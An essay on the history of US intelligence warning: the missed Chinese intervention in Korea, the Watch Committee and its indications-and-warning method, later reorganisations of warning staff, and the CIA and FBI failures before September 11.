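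CIA analysts had raised the possibility of Chinese intervention as early as July 8. On September 8 they wrote that they had no direct evidence that China had decided to intervene, but that it was well able to and its recent accusations of American aggression might be preparation for an open move. When China did not react at once to the landing, they became more confident that it would stay out. On October 12 they told Truman that full-scale intervention was "not probable in 1950" unless the Soviet Union decided on a global war. Mao and his colleagues had decided to fight about a week earlier, and their first armies crossed the Yalu River into Korea that month.

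Chinese troops attacked on October 25, badly damaged several South Korean regiments and an American one, and withdrew in early November. The CIA's analysts now accepted that the Chinese were in Korea, but suggested that they had come to guard the hydroelectric plants on the Yalu. On November 24 the CIA, the State Department and the military services agreed on an estimate that the evidence did not show conclusively whether China was committed to a full-scale offensive. That day, MacArthur began what he expected to be the war's last advance. Within days, thirty Chinese divisions attacked his forces, although American staff officers' charts had shown only twelve.

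Cohen (1988) argues in *The Chinese Intervention in Korea, 1950* that the analysts had enough information and judged it badly. In Washington, the CIA and the Joint Chiefs of Staff assumed that a big Chinese offensive would mean world war. In Tokyo, MacArthur's intelligence staff, run by Major General Charles Willoughby, counted the Chinese troops massing in Manchuria fairly well but misjudged how they would fight. Chinese divisions managed on 40 to 50 tons of supplies a day, while North Korean divisions had needed more than 200, most of which American aircraft had cut off. The Chinese also attacked at night and had few radios to intercept. Willoughby, who had spoken with certainty about Pearl Harbor in hindsight, questioned sixteen Chinese prisoners himself on October 30 and called them stragglers.

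If Cohen is right, giving the CIA more authority in 1950 might have made matters worse. In early November, MacArthur correctly rejected the agency's theory about the hydroelectric plants. Edmund Clubb, the head of the State Department's Office of Chinese Affairs, came closer to the truth than any other official. He argued for three weeks that China had large aims, but his department still agreed to the estimate of November 24.

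The Strategy Bridge's *Failure to Communicate* blames policymakers who wanted intelligence to confirm what they already thought. MacArthur did prefer good news, and at Wake Island on October 15 he told Truman that large-scale Chinese intervention was unlikely. But the CIA, which was not under MacArthur's command, had told the President the same thing three days earlier.

The best case for a structural explanation comes from Thomas Patton, a CIA analyst at the time, who wrote a reply to Rose. In *A Personal Perspective* (2002), Patton recalls that agencies had almost no regular way to discuss urgent intelligence with each other below the level of the directors. In his office, intercepted messages went to a single unit, which could show them to other analysts with clearance, but those analysts could not mention them in anything they published. Patton's unit could not count on seeing State Department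 or military reports, or even its colleagues' estimates.

From July 1950, ten analysts in that unit wrote a weekly summary for Truman of signs that the war might spread. They made three copies, one each for the President, the director and the files. One part of the agency was therefore sending Truman a list of worrying signs while another was sending him estimates that discounted the danger. Patton wrote from memory fifty years later, and he concedes that the summaries contained few real conclusions. Still, the restrictions he describes closely resemble those on MAGIC in 1941. Congress had tried to bring the evidence together in one agency, but the agency divided it again among its own staff.

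Rose reports that by early November the Americans had intercepted an order for 30,000 maps of Korea for Chinese forces in Manchuria, which Army intelligence reckoned was enough for thirty divisions. The CIA knew that China had the troops, since on November 8 it estimated that as many as 350,000 could be available within two months. The map order was evidence that China meant to use those troops. The people who drafted the November 24 estimate may not have known about the order, but Rose does not establish whether they did.

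The military also restricted the CIA in the field, as Zegart's argument would predict. Cohen found that MacArthur's command had some success in limiting the agency's agents in Korea. In October 1950 the Defense Department began a cable to MacArthur on the subject by assuring him that it did not question his authority over CIA operations in his theater. The agency still collected valuable information. On the day of the Wake Island meeting, South Korean irregulars under CIA leadership reported Chinese troops entering Korea, but Rose finds that nobody alerted Truman or MacArthur. Structure thus mattered more in the autumn than in June, but poor judgement did more damage both times.

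### What Walter Bedell Smith changed

In August, Truman had named Lieutenant General Walter Bedell Smith, Eisenhower's chief of staff during the Second World War, to replace Hillenkoetter. Neither Hillenkoetter nor any other senior CIA official had attended the National Security Council's meetings in the days after the June invasion. Smith took office on October 7, too late to do much about the estimate of October 12, which went to Truman with Smith's covering memorandum.

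On October 20 Smith met the Intelligence Advisory Committee, which included the heads of the departments' intelligence services. He stated the CIA's duty more plainly than section 102 did, telling them that the agency had the main responsibility for ensuring that surprise did not endanger the country again, as it had at Pearl Harbor and in Korea.

Smith's most important change was the Office of National Estimates, which began work in November under William Langer, a veteran of the research branch of the Office of Strategic Services. Smith had imagined a staff of 1,000, but Langer persuaded him that it should never exceed about fifty. One group drafted the estimates, and a board of senior officers reviewed them and settled differences with the departments. The office could ask other agencies directly for information, and the Intelligence Advisory Committee reviewed each estimate before it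 went to policymakers. Langer's staff also drew up a standing list of subjects for collection, which addressed the neglect that had left almost no intelligence coverage of North Korea.

Smith separated daily reporting from this work. On November 15 a new staff started a round-the-clock watch and took over the daily summary. The staff became part of the Office of Current Intelligence in January 1951. A year later Smith put the agency's analytical offices under a single deputy director.

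These changes gave the agency better access and more influence, but Smith made them without a new law, so they depended partly on his own standing. The departments kept their intelligence services and now regularly helped settle the text of each estimate. This made one agency's mistake more likely to be challenged, but it could not help when all the agencies made the same mistake, as they had in June.

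The November 24 estimate is not a fair test of Langer's work, because he had been in office for only eleven days when it appeared. It was more current than the June estimate, which had relied on information five weeks old, but its information still stopped at November 15, nine days before MacArthur's advance. Estimates that several agencies had to agree on were better suited to strategic warning than to detecting an attack days away.

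## The Watch Committee and its successors

The Watch Committee, a group of senior officers from the intelligence agencies, met every week until 1975 to look for signs of an attack that might be only days away. The committee and the offices that followed it existed to look for danger and raise the alarm. They were the nearest thing the United States had to a warning owner during the Cold War. The last of these offices closed in 2011.

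### How the indications method works

The committee's staff used a method they called indications and warning. Analysts list in advance the steps an enemy has to take before attacking, then watch for them continuously. *The Monitoring of War Indicators*, by Thomas Patton, describes how they did it. Patton was the CIA analyst whose unit wrote Truman's weekly summaries in 1950.

Patton distinguishes an indicator from an indication. An indicator is an action the Soviet Union would have to take before it was ready to fight, such as calling up reservists. An indication is evidence that it is taking that action, such as a traveler's report that half the men in a factory have left for the army.

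Analysts write the list by working backward from the attack. They ask what the enemy's army, air force, railways and hospitals would have to do first, and which of these steps are so costly or urgent that leaders would probably take them only after deciding to fight. Patton sorted the steps into four stages. Long-range steps add military strength without committing anyone to war. Medium-range steps prepare the country or its forces in general, short-range steps put forces in position for a particular attack, and immediate steps come just before it.

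Analysts then have to turn each step into something a person or a machine can notice. "Civil defense preparations" is too vague to look for. Patton made it specific for American embassy staff in Moscow, who were to notice during their daily routine whether some subway stations had closed and whether fire engines were missing from their usual places. He planned separate lists for each kind of source, including radar monitors, people who listened to Soviet broadcasts and travelers looking out train windows. Other lists would name particular places and units to watch.

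An observation means little until someone compares it with what is normal, and what is normal changes. Euan Davis points out in *A Watchman for All Seasons* that the Soviet Navy did not keep a surface squadron in the Mediterranean year-round before the 1967 Arab-Israeli war. Afterwards it always had one there, so a presence that would once have alarmed analysts became routine.

A short list for a Soviet attack on Western Europe might look like this. Most of the steps are examples from Patton, Grabo and Euan Davis, while the observers and the normal levels are illustrative.

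| Stage | What the Soviets must do | What someone could see | Who looks | Normal level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long range | Improve bases near the front | New airfields | Reconnaissance aircraft | A few projects a year |
| Medium range | Call up reservists and take over civilian transport | Crowded troop trains, missing trucks | Attachés and rail travelers | Call-ups at fixed times of year |
| Short range | Move divisions to assembly areas | Empty barracks, convoys heading west | Observers in Germany | Seasonal exercises |
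| Short range | Send submarines to sea | Submarines outside their usual areas | Naval patrols | A steady number on patrol |
| Immediate | Protect Moscow against retaliation | Closed subway stations, missing fire engines | Embassy staff | All stations open |

Suppose observers in Germany report empty barracks. The troops could be on an exercise, so the analyst asks collectors to look for the other steps that should accompany an attack. Patton thought this search was one of the method's main uses, because analysts can see from the list what to look for next.

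Grabo recommends weighing what comes back with Bayes' theorem, a rule for revising a probability given new evidence. Suppose the analyst puts the chance that the empty barracks mean an attack at 1 in 100. Crowded troop trains are about as likely in a big exercise as before an attack, so they don't change the estimate. Closed subway stations might be twenty times as likely before an attack as in an exercise, so they would raise the odds from 1:99 to 20:99, a probability of about 17 per cent. Grabo thinks that even a 10 per cent chance of an attack on Pearl Harbor would probably have led commanders to disperse the fleet.

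Patton wanted analysts to report early and in stages. They would first tell officials that they were uneasy, then say which further steps would mean war was near, and say that an attack was coming only when they were convinced of it.

The method works best against an enemy who has to make large, visible preparations. Patton admitted that his colleagues had no satisfactory list for missiles, and Euan Davis thought a surprise attack with missiles alone might produce almost no indications. The method also works less well in a local crisis where an army is already in place and waiting for a political decision, because the army need not take any further military steps before the order to attack.

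### The weekly watch

The first indicator lists date from 1948, when officials feared that the Red Army would seize Berlin. According to Sayle's *The Next War* (2025), British analysts gave the Americans a checklist for East Germany, and the Americans expanded it to 112 indicators. The British cut the American version to 81 for their own use. In late 1949 the committee of American intelligence chiefs asked each member agency to name two "check list officers" to follow the indicators and meet informally. By January 1950 the Army thought this was not enough. After the invasion of South Korea, the intelligence chiefs merged an existing watch group with the Army's own and set up the formal Watch Committee that autumn.

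Some officials hoped to mechanize the watching. At the Air Defense Command in Colorado Springs, staff plugged each indication into a wall board, and an indicator changed from yellow to red to black as the plugs accumulated. G. G. Crean, who chaired Canada's Joint Intelligence Committee, visited in March 1954 and saw that a plug could not represent a political situation and that nobody regularly reconsidered the old plugs. He reported that the whole board might turn black without a war following.

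The committee gained a permanent staff in 1954, the National Indications Center. That year the National Security Council also agreed to share with the committee all significant information relevant to its work, "without restriction because of source, policy or operational sensitivity", which was far more access than any office had in 1941. This included American military and diplomatic moves, since an analyst who did not know about them might mistake a Soviet reaction for preparation to attack. If a department objected, the President would decide.

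When Patton wrote, the Center had a staff of 25, and its intelligence officers held the rank of colonel or naval captain. The deputy director of central intelligence chaired the committee. From Friday to Monday the staff and the agencies screened reports, and on Tuesday each agency held its own preparatory meeting. The committee met for two or three hours on Wednesday morning and drafted its conclusions during the meeting. Members cleared these with their agency heads that afternoon, analysts checked the supporting text on Thursday, and the printed report went out on Friday. In a crisis the committee could move much faster, and at least once it sent the White House a conclusion less than an hour after its members were called to meet.

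The committee therefore had access and a duty, and its weekly reports left the kind of record that investigators lacked after Pearl Harbor. It had less of an independent voice, because its conclusions went out as the agreed views of the agency heads. Its duty was also narrow. It watched mainly for attacks by the Soviet Union, China and their allies, and followed other regions when it thought Communist governments might exploit trouble there.

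### Cuba, Czechoslovakia and the 1973 war

In 1962 the Soviet Union secretly moved nuclear missiles to Cuba. Grabo writes that any political hints of the plan were ambiguous, and Euan Davis calls the crisis a well-remembered case of deception. Both defend the warning system, but neither claims it warned of the missiles. The lists probably suited this danger poorly, because shipping weapons to an ally does not require the mobilisation that precedes an invasion of Europe.

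Czechoslovakia in 1968 suited the method better. The Soviet government was openly angry about the liberal reforms in Prague, and its army had to assemble in large numbers. According to Euan Davis, the warning system reported several weeks before the August 20 invasion that Soviet forces were ready to intervene if the Kremlin thought it necessary. Other intelligence officers argued that Moscow would hold back for fear of international disapproval.

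Davis offers this as a fair example of what strategic warning can achieve. But the CIA's report of June 20, 1950, had likewise covered only what North Korea could do. The 1968 warning was more useful because it came weeks ahead and set out what the decision depended on. Even so, Grabo thinks that no amount of warning would have changed the military outcome in Czechoslovakia.

The system performed worst in October 1973, when American agencies failed to warn that Egypt and Syria would attack Israel. Officials spent the next nine months reviewing how warning worked. Marchio, in *Tackling Today's Intelligence Challenges* (2026), treats the war as the main reason for reforming the Watch Committee. An Arab-Israeli war was at the edge of the committee's responsibilities, which may explain why it did not take the lead, but not why the regional analysts, whose job was to watch for such a war, also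 missed it.

### Colby splits the job

William Colby had become director of central intelligence only a month before the war, but officials had been complaining about the Watch Committee since before he took over. In 1972 an assistant secretary of defense commissioned a study that recommended restructuring it drastically. A CIA background paper attributed the "bland quality" of the committee's reports to the need to find wording that every agency could accept. Patton had regarded the same joint drafting as a protection against false alarms. Both views could be right, because a committee that has to agree will issue fewer correct alarms as well as fewer false ones.

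Henry Kissinger, then national security adviser and secretary of state, complained in August 1974 that important intelligence often did not reach him or the President before a crisis. The agencies had not warned that India was planning the nuclear test it carried out that May.

To fix the committee, some officials wanted it to watch for every kind of crisis, while others wanted it to concentrate on the Soviet Union and China. Colby told policymakers that the committee's narrow charter had given it little occasion to warn, but he told his fellow intelligence chiefs that it had neglected major issues for small ones.

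Colby responded by splitting the job of warning in two. He gave warning of possible attacks by the Soviet bloc, China or North Korea, which officials called "big W" warning, to a new Strategic Warning Staff, which replaced the committee and its Center on March 3, 1975. Warning of everything else, or "small w" warning, went to the national intelligence officers, senior officials who each covered a region or subject. Colby's staff had concluded that policymakers "are not warned unless they are told they are being warned", so these officers prepared a new document, the alert memorandum, whose only purpose was to tell them so.

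The new staff was to have ten analysts from seven agencies and services, according to the CIA's *Changes in the Strategic Warning Mechanism* (1975). It could put forward its own interpretation and record disagreements, so it did not have to limit its warnings to what everyone could accept. Its head normally sent warnings to Colby, but could send them straight to the President when time was short. It could therefore warn more directly than the Watch Committee. But the departments were slow to support it, and in October 1975 it still had no analysts from the State Department, the Army or the Navy.

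The alert memoranda did better at first. Officials issued fifteen in the first year, and Colby's evaluators found that senior officials read them. Staff of the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff said he seldom learned anything new from the memoranda, but they focused his attention on a particular danger, an effect that would quickly fade if many more were issued. Marchio reports that Colby later admitted to some false alarms but thought other warnings had led officials to act and prevent what the analysts predicted.

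Colby left in early 1976, and other officials who had backed the changes soon moved on. The agencies issued no alert memoranda from August 1976 until late 1978, a period that included much of the unrest that brought down the Shah of Iran.

### One officer for warning

In August 1978 a House committee urged the director to put a senior official in charge of warning. The director created the post of National Intelligence Officer for Warning that October, according to the CIA's *Quo Vadis the Strategic Warning Staff* (1981). A directive of May 1979 set out the officer's duties, which were to look for interpretations other analysts had neglected, recommend warnings to the director, and supervise the Strategic Warning Staff. Like the head of that staff, he could warn the President directly in an emergency.

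He had too few people to cover the world. By January 1981 his own office had two professionals, while the Strategic Warning Staff had positions for twelve professionals and five clerks. The larger staff worked at the Pentagon, a shuttle-bus ride from his office at CIA headquarters. Some colleagues described the strategic warning analysts as people sitting around waiting for World War III. The staff spent nearly all its time on the Soviet Union and China, but 24 of the 31 alert memoranda issued since his post was created concerned other places.

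In October 1982 a National Warning Staff replaced the Strategic Warning Staff to support the officer directly. Marchio cites the intelligence scholar Philip Davies, who credits the agencies with accurate alert memoranda on the Polish crisis, the start of the Iran-Iraq War and the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Without a count of the false alarms and misses from the same years, these successes do not show how well the system worked.

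### The task force of 1992

After the Soviet Union collapsed, the director of central intelligence (DCI), Robert Gates, asked a task force whether the warning system still made sense. The DCI Task Force heard from 47 witnesses, and its report, *Improving Intelligence Warning* (1992), called the national system "more of an illusion than a reality". The DCI's directive divided responsibility among so many people that nobody was accountable for the whole system. The post of warning officer had helped, but it had become a substitute for a real program across the agencies. Outside the military, most warning came as a by-product of other work.

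The task force also believed that before every major warning failure of the previous fifty years, the agencies had enough information but failed to put it together and interpret it. This claim is too strong, because American codebreakers had barely listened to North Korea before June 1950, and in 1941 they could not read the Japanese naval messages that might have revealed the carriers.

The task force's recommendations followed from its complaint about accountability. It wanted the director to endorse a common strategy and promote the warning officer to vice chairman of the National Intelligence Council, the body to which the national intelligence officers belonged. It wanted every major agency to have its own small warning unit. It also recommended a simpler structure, a revised directive and a wider definition of warning that could include economic and environmental dangers.

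Gates accepted much of this in July, as the Director of Central Intelligence's *Warning* (1992) records. He approved the warning units and moved the National Warning Staff to the same location as the officer it served. He declined to create the vice chairmanship, saying he could change the officer's status later if the officer's authority proved too weak. He also rejected the wider definition, writing that warning meant sounding an alarm and that the system should cover events no more than six months away. Gentry and Gordon's horizon for strategic warning begins at six months, so by their definition Gates had excluded most strategic warning.

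Gates's most interesting change was to require agencies to answer warnings in writing. The warning officer, or a warning unit acting through him, could send a report to the director and the heads of the agencies. Each agency then had to reply by a deadline the officer set, while another official reported what collectors were doing on the subject. The officer sent the replies to the director, who decided whether the warning should go to policymakers. Gates wanted to prevent a large number of false alarms, but also to make sure that nobody could simply dismiss a warning.

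### A separate staff or every analyst

Nineteen years later, in 2011, James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, abolished both the post of warning officer and the National Warning Staff. Marchio attributes the decision to their reduced role after September 11, when the agencies concentrated overwhelmingly on terrorism. Clapper was also cutting his office around that time, and said he had decided to reduce or eliminate functions outside its core missions that neither law nor executive order required, according to FAS's *Office of Director of National Intelligence to be Downsized*. The warning post was vulnerable to such cuts because its authority came from a director's directive.

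*Change and Continuity* describes Clapper's preference for making one manager accountable for all intelligence work on each region or subject. Under that model, an expert on Iran would presumably be responsible for warning about Iran. Yet in the winter before the post ended, protests had spread from Tunisia to Egypt and Libya. DVIDS's *DIA Five-Year Plan Updates Strategic Warning Mission* reports that the protests led officials at the Defense Intelligence Agency to conclude that indications and warning needed new energy.

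Gentry and Gordon say the agencies then fell back on the idea that every analyst is a warning analyst. The foreword to Jack Davis's 2002 paper had already called this a longstanding conviction of the CIA's analysis directorate, and the 1979 directive had given everyone in the agencies some responsibility for detecting danger. So for three decades the agencies had both a warning officer and a general duty to warn.

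The case for relying on regional analysts is that they know the countries. In 1976 a senior CIA official argued that the Strategic Warning Staff was not equipped to warn of war and that the whole intelligence community should have that job. A small staff cannot match the knowledge of people who study one army for years, and if it always seems to be predicting disaster, those people will stop listening. Even Grabo thought it wrong to leave warning to a few specialists, because an expert on an obscure subject may be the first to notice something odd.

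Grabo still wanted some analysts to work only on warning. She was a warning analyst for thirty years and a senior researcher for the Watch Committee throughout its existence. She argued that regional analysts have to read every new report, attend meetings and answer questions in a crisis. The best warning tends to come from someone who has followed the evidence for weeks or months and remembers how the trouble began. Patton also preferred a small group who would keep pressing the question, and compared teaching every analyst to think about warning to "a campaign against sin".

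She also believed that in warning failures the minority had more often been right. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the prevailing view in a failure is wrong by definition, and minorities who predicted wars that never came tend to be forgotten. Her argument about time is better, and the 1992 task force supports it. Its members found that warning analysts used the same sources and reasoning as other analysts, but were more likely to spot a threat because they were looking for one. Staff at the National Security Council and the Defense Department also told them that the warning officer often saw new dangers before others did.

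The evidence therefore favors keeping a small separate staff, but not letting it judge alone. Gates's rule addressed the usual objection that regional experts will ignore such a staff. The experts could still dispute a warning, but they had to do so in writing by a deadline, and the director would see both the warning and their answer.

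## September 11: warnings spread across the CIA, the FBI and other agencies

On September 11, 2001, nineteen men from al-Qaeda, the Islamist organization that Osama bin Laden led from Afghanistan, hijacked four American airliners. They flew two into the World Trade Center in New York and one into the Pentagon, and the fourth crashed in Pennsylvania. Nearly 3,000 people died. The CIA had known since March 2000 that one of the hijackers had flown to Los Angeles and that another had an American visa.

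Several agencies shared the work of preventing such an attack. The CIA followed terrorists abroad, the National Security Agency (NSA) intercepted their communications, and the FBI investigated them inside the United States. The State Department issued visas and kept a watchlist of suspected terrorists. The Immigration and Naturalization Service checked people at the border, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulated airline security.

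### The warning that leaders received

Leaders had strategic warning of terrorism inside the United States six years before the attacks. In July 1995 the intelligence agencies predicted terrorist attacks there in a National Intelligence Estimate, their most formal joint judgement, and listed the White House, the Capitol, Wall Street and civil aviation among the vulnerable targets. Their 1997 update devoted three sentences to bin Laden and did not mention al-Qaeda, although they had learned by then that he headed his own terrorist group. They completed no other estimate on terrorism before the attacks. The 9/11 Commission thought this mattered because a national estimate often prompts debate across the government, and officials never settled whether al-Qaeda was a familiar nuisance or a new kind of enemy.

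The warnings of 2001 were more urgent. The President's Daily Brief carried more than 40 articles relating to bin Laden between January 20 and September 10, according to *The System Was Blinking Red*, the 9/11 Commission report's chapter on that summer. On June 28 Richard Clarke wrote to Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser, that he and analysts at four agencies expected a major attack in July.

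The government responded vigorously abroad. American commanders put troops in six countries on the highest alert, and the Fifth Fleet left its port in Bahrain. The State Department closed the embassy in Yemen. Operations involving 20 countries targeted al-Qaeda's associates and may have averted attacks on two or three embassies.

Very little changed at home. On July 5 Clarke met officials from the immigration service, the FAA, the Coast Guard and other domestic agencies. Attendees recalled being told not to pass on the threat information, which they took to mean they could brief their superiors but not warn their field offices. The immigration service's representative asked for a summary she could share but never received one.

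President George W. Bush had asked several times whether any of the threats pointed to the United States, so CIA analysts wrote him an article titled "Bin Ladin Determined To Strike in US", which he received on August 6. It was the 36th item on bin Laden or al-Qaeda in his daily brief that year and the first about an attack at home. The analysts reported suspicious activity "consistent with preparations for hijackings or other types of attacks" and said the FBI was conducting about 70 related investigations, a figure the CIA had repeated from the FBI without examining it. Bush told the Commission that he regarded the article as historical and found the 70 investigations heartening. The Commission found no sign that Bush and his top advisers discussed an al-Qaeda attack at home again before September 11.

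Judged by whether it raised readiness, the warning succeeded abroad but not at home. The Commission traced the difference to a gap between the agencies. Those that worked overseas watched for attacks there, and the domestic agencies waited for evidence of terrorists already living in the United States, so nobody was looking for foreigners who would enter the country to attack it.

Few of the summer's reports gave any details of time, place, method or target, so leaders had no tactical warning. Lower-level officials had more specific evidence about two future hijackers, flight schools and one suspicious student pilot.

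### Mihdhar and Hazmi

In late 1999 NSA analysts studied the communications of men called Khalid, Nawaf and Salem and suspected they were part of "an operational cadre". The analysts could have found Nawaf's surname, al-Hazmi, in the NSA's own database. They didn't look for it because the NSA saw its job as answering other agencies' requests, and no agency had asked for the name.

In January 2000 the CIA tracked Khalid al-Mihdhar to a meeting in Kuala Lumpur and learned he had an American visa. On January 5 an FBI officer on loan to the CIA's Counterterrorist Center drafted a message to inform the FBI. According to the CIA Office of Inspector General's *OIG Report on CIA Accountability With Respect to the 9/11 Attacks* (2005), nobody sent it, apparently because it was in the wrong format or needed editing. The same day another officer at the Center cabled colleagues that the FBI had the information.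 The inspector general could not establish whether this was true.

The CIA lost the two men in Bangkok, and on January 15 they landed in Los Angeles. In March, CIA officers abroad reported Hazmi's flight. From January through March, 50 to 60 people, including officers on loan from the FBI and the NSA, read at least one of six cables about the pair's travel. None of them put either man on the watchlist.

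Mihdhar and Hazmi moved to San Diego, where they used their real names and got to know an FBI informant. The informant's FBI handler later testified that he could have found the two men "within a few days" if someone had told him of the concerns about them (Reza, Connell and Lopez, *Hijackers in San Diego Weren't Hiding*).

In January 2001 a source shared by the CIA and the FBI identified another man in a photograph from Kuala Lumpur as Khallad, who had helped direct al-Qaeda's bombing of the destroyer USS *Cole* three months earlier. This made Mihdhar look more dangerous, but the CIA did not resume its search for him or inform the FBI agents investigating the bombing. The FBI agent who attended interviews with the source did not speak his language and had no access to the detailed internal cables that recorded what he said.

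On June 11, CIA and FBI officials met in New York to discuss the *Cole* bombing. An FBI analyst showed the investigators pictures from Kuala Lumpur but believed she could not share the NSA reports that explained them. A CIA analyst in the room knew about Mihdhar's visa and Hazmi's flight to Los Angeles. Nobody asked him what he knew, and he did not volunteer it. Mihdhar, who had left the country a year earlier, received a new visa two days after the meeting and flew to New York on July 4.

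A CIA official had asked another FBI analyst, on loan to the CIA's bin Laden unit, to review the old cables in her free time. On August 21 she finally pieced the information together. Both men were on the watchlist by August 24. On August 28 FBI headquarters asked the New York office to look for Mihdhar, but marked the request "Routine", which allowed 30 days for a response. The office assigned the search to one agent, who had never handled a counterterrorism lead before. On September 11 he sent a request for help to Los Angeles.

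### Phoenix and Minneapolis

In July 2001 an FBI agent in Phoenix wrote to headquarters and two colleagues in New York. He had noticed how many people "of investigative interest" were attending civil aviation schools in Arizona, and suspected that bin Laden was sending students to them. He proposed that headquarters list the country's flight schools, contact them, discuss his theory with the intelligence agencies and seek visa information on applicants.

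Headquarters did none of this. The managers named on the agent's memorandum did not see it until after the attacks. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Handling of Intelligence Information* (2005) explains that the FBI's computer system did not notify the people named on a document unless its sender had also assigned them a task. The agent was more worried about bombs on aircraft than about suicide pilots. The Commission did not believe that prompt action on his memorandum would have uncovered the plot. Prompt action might, however, have led headquarters to take the next case more seriously.

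In Minnesota, Zacarias Moussaoui started training on a Boeing 747 simulator on August 13. He knew little about flying and could not plausibly explain the $32,000 in his bank account. The Minneapolis FBI opened an investigation on August 15, and the agent in charge of the case concluded that he was an extremist planning an attack connected with his training. The immigration service arrested him for overstaying his visa, but FBI headquarters would not seek a warrant to search his laptop. When a headquarters agent accused the Minneapolis office of trying to alarm people, a supervisor there replied that he wanted to stop someone "taking a plane and crashing into the World Trade Center".

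George Tenet, the director of central intelligence, heard about Moussaoui on August 23 in a briefing titled "Islamic Extremist Learns to Fly". He considered it the FBI's case and did not raise it with the Bureau or the White House. The FBI's acting director, Thomas Pickard, learned of the arrest and of the search for Mihdhar only on September 11. Two days later British intelligence reported that Moussaoui had attended an al-Qaeda training camp. Ahmed Ressam, an al-Qaeda plotter who was already cooperating with American investigators, also recognized him from the camps. The Commission thought either report would have secured the warrant.

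### The wall and other barriers

Some of the barriers were legal. Under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978, the FBI could search a suspect without evidence of a crime if it showed probable cause that he was the agent of a foreign power. The French government linked Moussaoui to a rebel leader in Chechnya, but FBI headquarters did not think this was enough to meet that standard.

The same law led to what officials called "the wall" between intelligence and criminal investigations. Judges and Justice Department lawyers worried that prosecutors would use intelligence warrants to avoid the rules for ordinary ones, so they held that gathering intelligence had to be the primary purpose of an intelligence warrant. In 1995 the department issued procedures on what intelligence agents could share with prosecutors. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of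 the FBI's Handling of Intelligence Information* (2006), a fuller release of the same review, also lists later requirements from the court that grants these warrants. Officials also needed the Justice Department's permission before sharing the NSA's reports with criminal investigators.

In late August a *Cole* investigator in New York read the request to find Mihdhar and wanted to join the search. An FBI analyst told him that the wall forbade it because he was a criminal agent. He wrote back that "someday someone will die". The 9/11 Commission found that the analyst had misunderstood the rules. He could have searched for Mihdhar under the existing *Cole* case, and the NSA had approved giving him its information. The Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General found that staff at FBI headquarters were generally unfamiliar with the 1995 procedures. Congress could have removed the legal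 barrier in Moussaoui's case, but in Mihdhar's someone only needed to explain the existing law.

Other barriers came from habit and neglect. CIA employees believed that at least one of the FBI officers on loan to the Counterterrorist Center was there to make sure information reached the Bureau. The FBI officers did not think that was their job, and neither agency had put the officers' duties in writing. In the FBI's New York office, a squad of as many as 25 people shared one secure telephone.

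The CIA Office of Inspector General blamed poor guidance and oversight, and denied that reluctance to share information was the main problem. That explanation fits the unsent message of January 2000 better than the New York meeting, because the CIA analyst later said he was not authorized to answer the FBI's questions about CIA information.

### Why the Counterterrorist Center did not own the problem

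The Commission found that no one was "firmly in charge" in any of these cases. James Pavitt, who ran the CIA's clandestine operations, told the Commission that officers in the field had the lead, but also that the Counterterrorist Center was supposed to coordinate all the work. The head of the Center's al-Qaeda unit said he had not thought it was his job to direct the pursuit of Mihdhar and Hazmi.

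The Counterterrorist Center should have been the obvious owner of the warning. The CIA had set it up in 1986 to bring counterterrorism work into one office, and its mission included analyzing intelligence from every source and coordinating the other agencies. It had staff from the FBI, the NSA, the FAA and the State Department, and it had taken over responsibility for warning of terrorist attacks from the national intelligence officer for warning.

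The Center therefore had the duty to warn, but most of its effort went into operations against terrorists abroad. Its 30 to 40 analysts worked mainly on intelligence collection. Tenet recognized in late 2000 that they were doing too little strategic analysis. The Center created a branch for it in July 2001, but the branch's chief did not start until September 10.

The CIA's Counterterrorist Center also did not draw up a list of indicators that terrorists might use aircraft as weapons, as the Watch Committee's staff had done for a Soviet attack. An obvious indicator would have been terrorists trying to learn to fly large jets. With such a list, the Phoenix memorandum and Moussaoui's arrest might have stood out. The 9/11 Commission wrote that the Cold War warning methods had not failed but "were not really tried".

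Officials had considered the possibility of a suicide hijacking before September 11. FAA analysts discussed it in August 1999 but thought it unlikely, because it would give hijackers no chance to bargain for the release of prisoners. Clarke had worried about terrorists using aircraft since the 1996 Atlanta Olympics. The Commission therefore called for making imagination routine, so that somebody would have to test such ideas and act on them. Its argument benefits from hindsight, since analysts would have needed lists of warning signs for many other kinds of attack as well.

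The Center's main weakness was its limited access to information. It depended on the FBI for evidence from inside the United States, and FBI headquarters often did not know what its field offices held. The Center also failed to combine the information it already had. It gave responsibility for Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, the planner of the attacks, to a branch that hunted fugitives. In the summer of 2001 it received reports that he was sending recruits to the United States, and on August 28 a cable revealed that his nickname was Mukhtar. The Center had been following an unidentified al-Qaeda planner called Mukhtar since the spring, but nobody realized that he was Khalid Sheikh Mohammed.

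The CIA's Counterterrorist Center had strong access to the President because its warnings reached him through Tenet, who met him almost daily. Tenet had less influence over the other agencies. In a December 1998 memorandum, he wrote, "We are at war", and demanded that the agencies spare no resources against bin Laden. The head of the NSA thought the memorandum applied only to the CIA, while CIA officials thought it was meant for everyone else. Tenet had little control over the other agencies' budgets, although the CIA Office of Inspector General found that he did not use all the powers he had. It also found that CIA managers had moved money out of counterterrorism during these years and that the Center had not spent all the money that remained.

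Accountability was in one respect better than in 1941, because investigators could establish who had opened which cable. The inspector general recommended that a board review the performance of several senior officials, including Tenet. Porter Goss, then the CIA's director, declined to convene the board.

Clarke's interagency group at the White House was the other possible owner of the warning. It brought foreign and domestic agencies together, and Clarke could write directly to Rice. But he could not see information that the CIA, the FBI and the NSA had kept internal, and his group did not tell domestic agencies how to respond to the threats. Rice and her deputy did not think coordinating domestic agencies was their job.

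Several of these failures resembled those at Pearl Harbor. Rules protecting secret sources kept evidence from the people who could use it, just as they had kept MAGIC from Kimmel and Short. Tenet assumed the FBI was handling Moussaoui, much as Short had believed the Navy was flying long-range patrols. But in 1941 no agency had the job of combining the evidence, whereas in 2001 both the CIA and its Counterterrorist Center did, though neither had authority inside the United States, where the FBI was responsible. Washington had also at least told the commanders in Hawaii to prepare for war, while in 2001 nobody gave the domestic agencies a plan.

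### Organization or policy

In *Spying Blind*, Zegart (2007) blames the agencies' failure to adapt after the Cold War. She identifies three weaknesses: cultures that resisted new tasks, promotion systems that rewarded the wrong work, and a structure that left nobody able to match resources to priorities. The FBI declared terrorism its top priority in 1998, but three years later only 6 per cent of its staff worked on it. New agents received more vacation time than counterterrorism training. Zegart rejects explanations based on individual mistakes, and notes that the agencies had ignored most of the reforms proposed in the 1990s.

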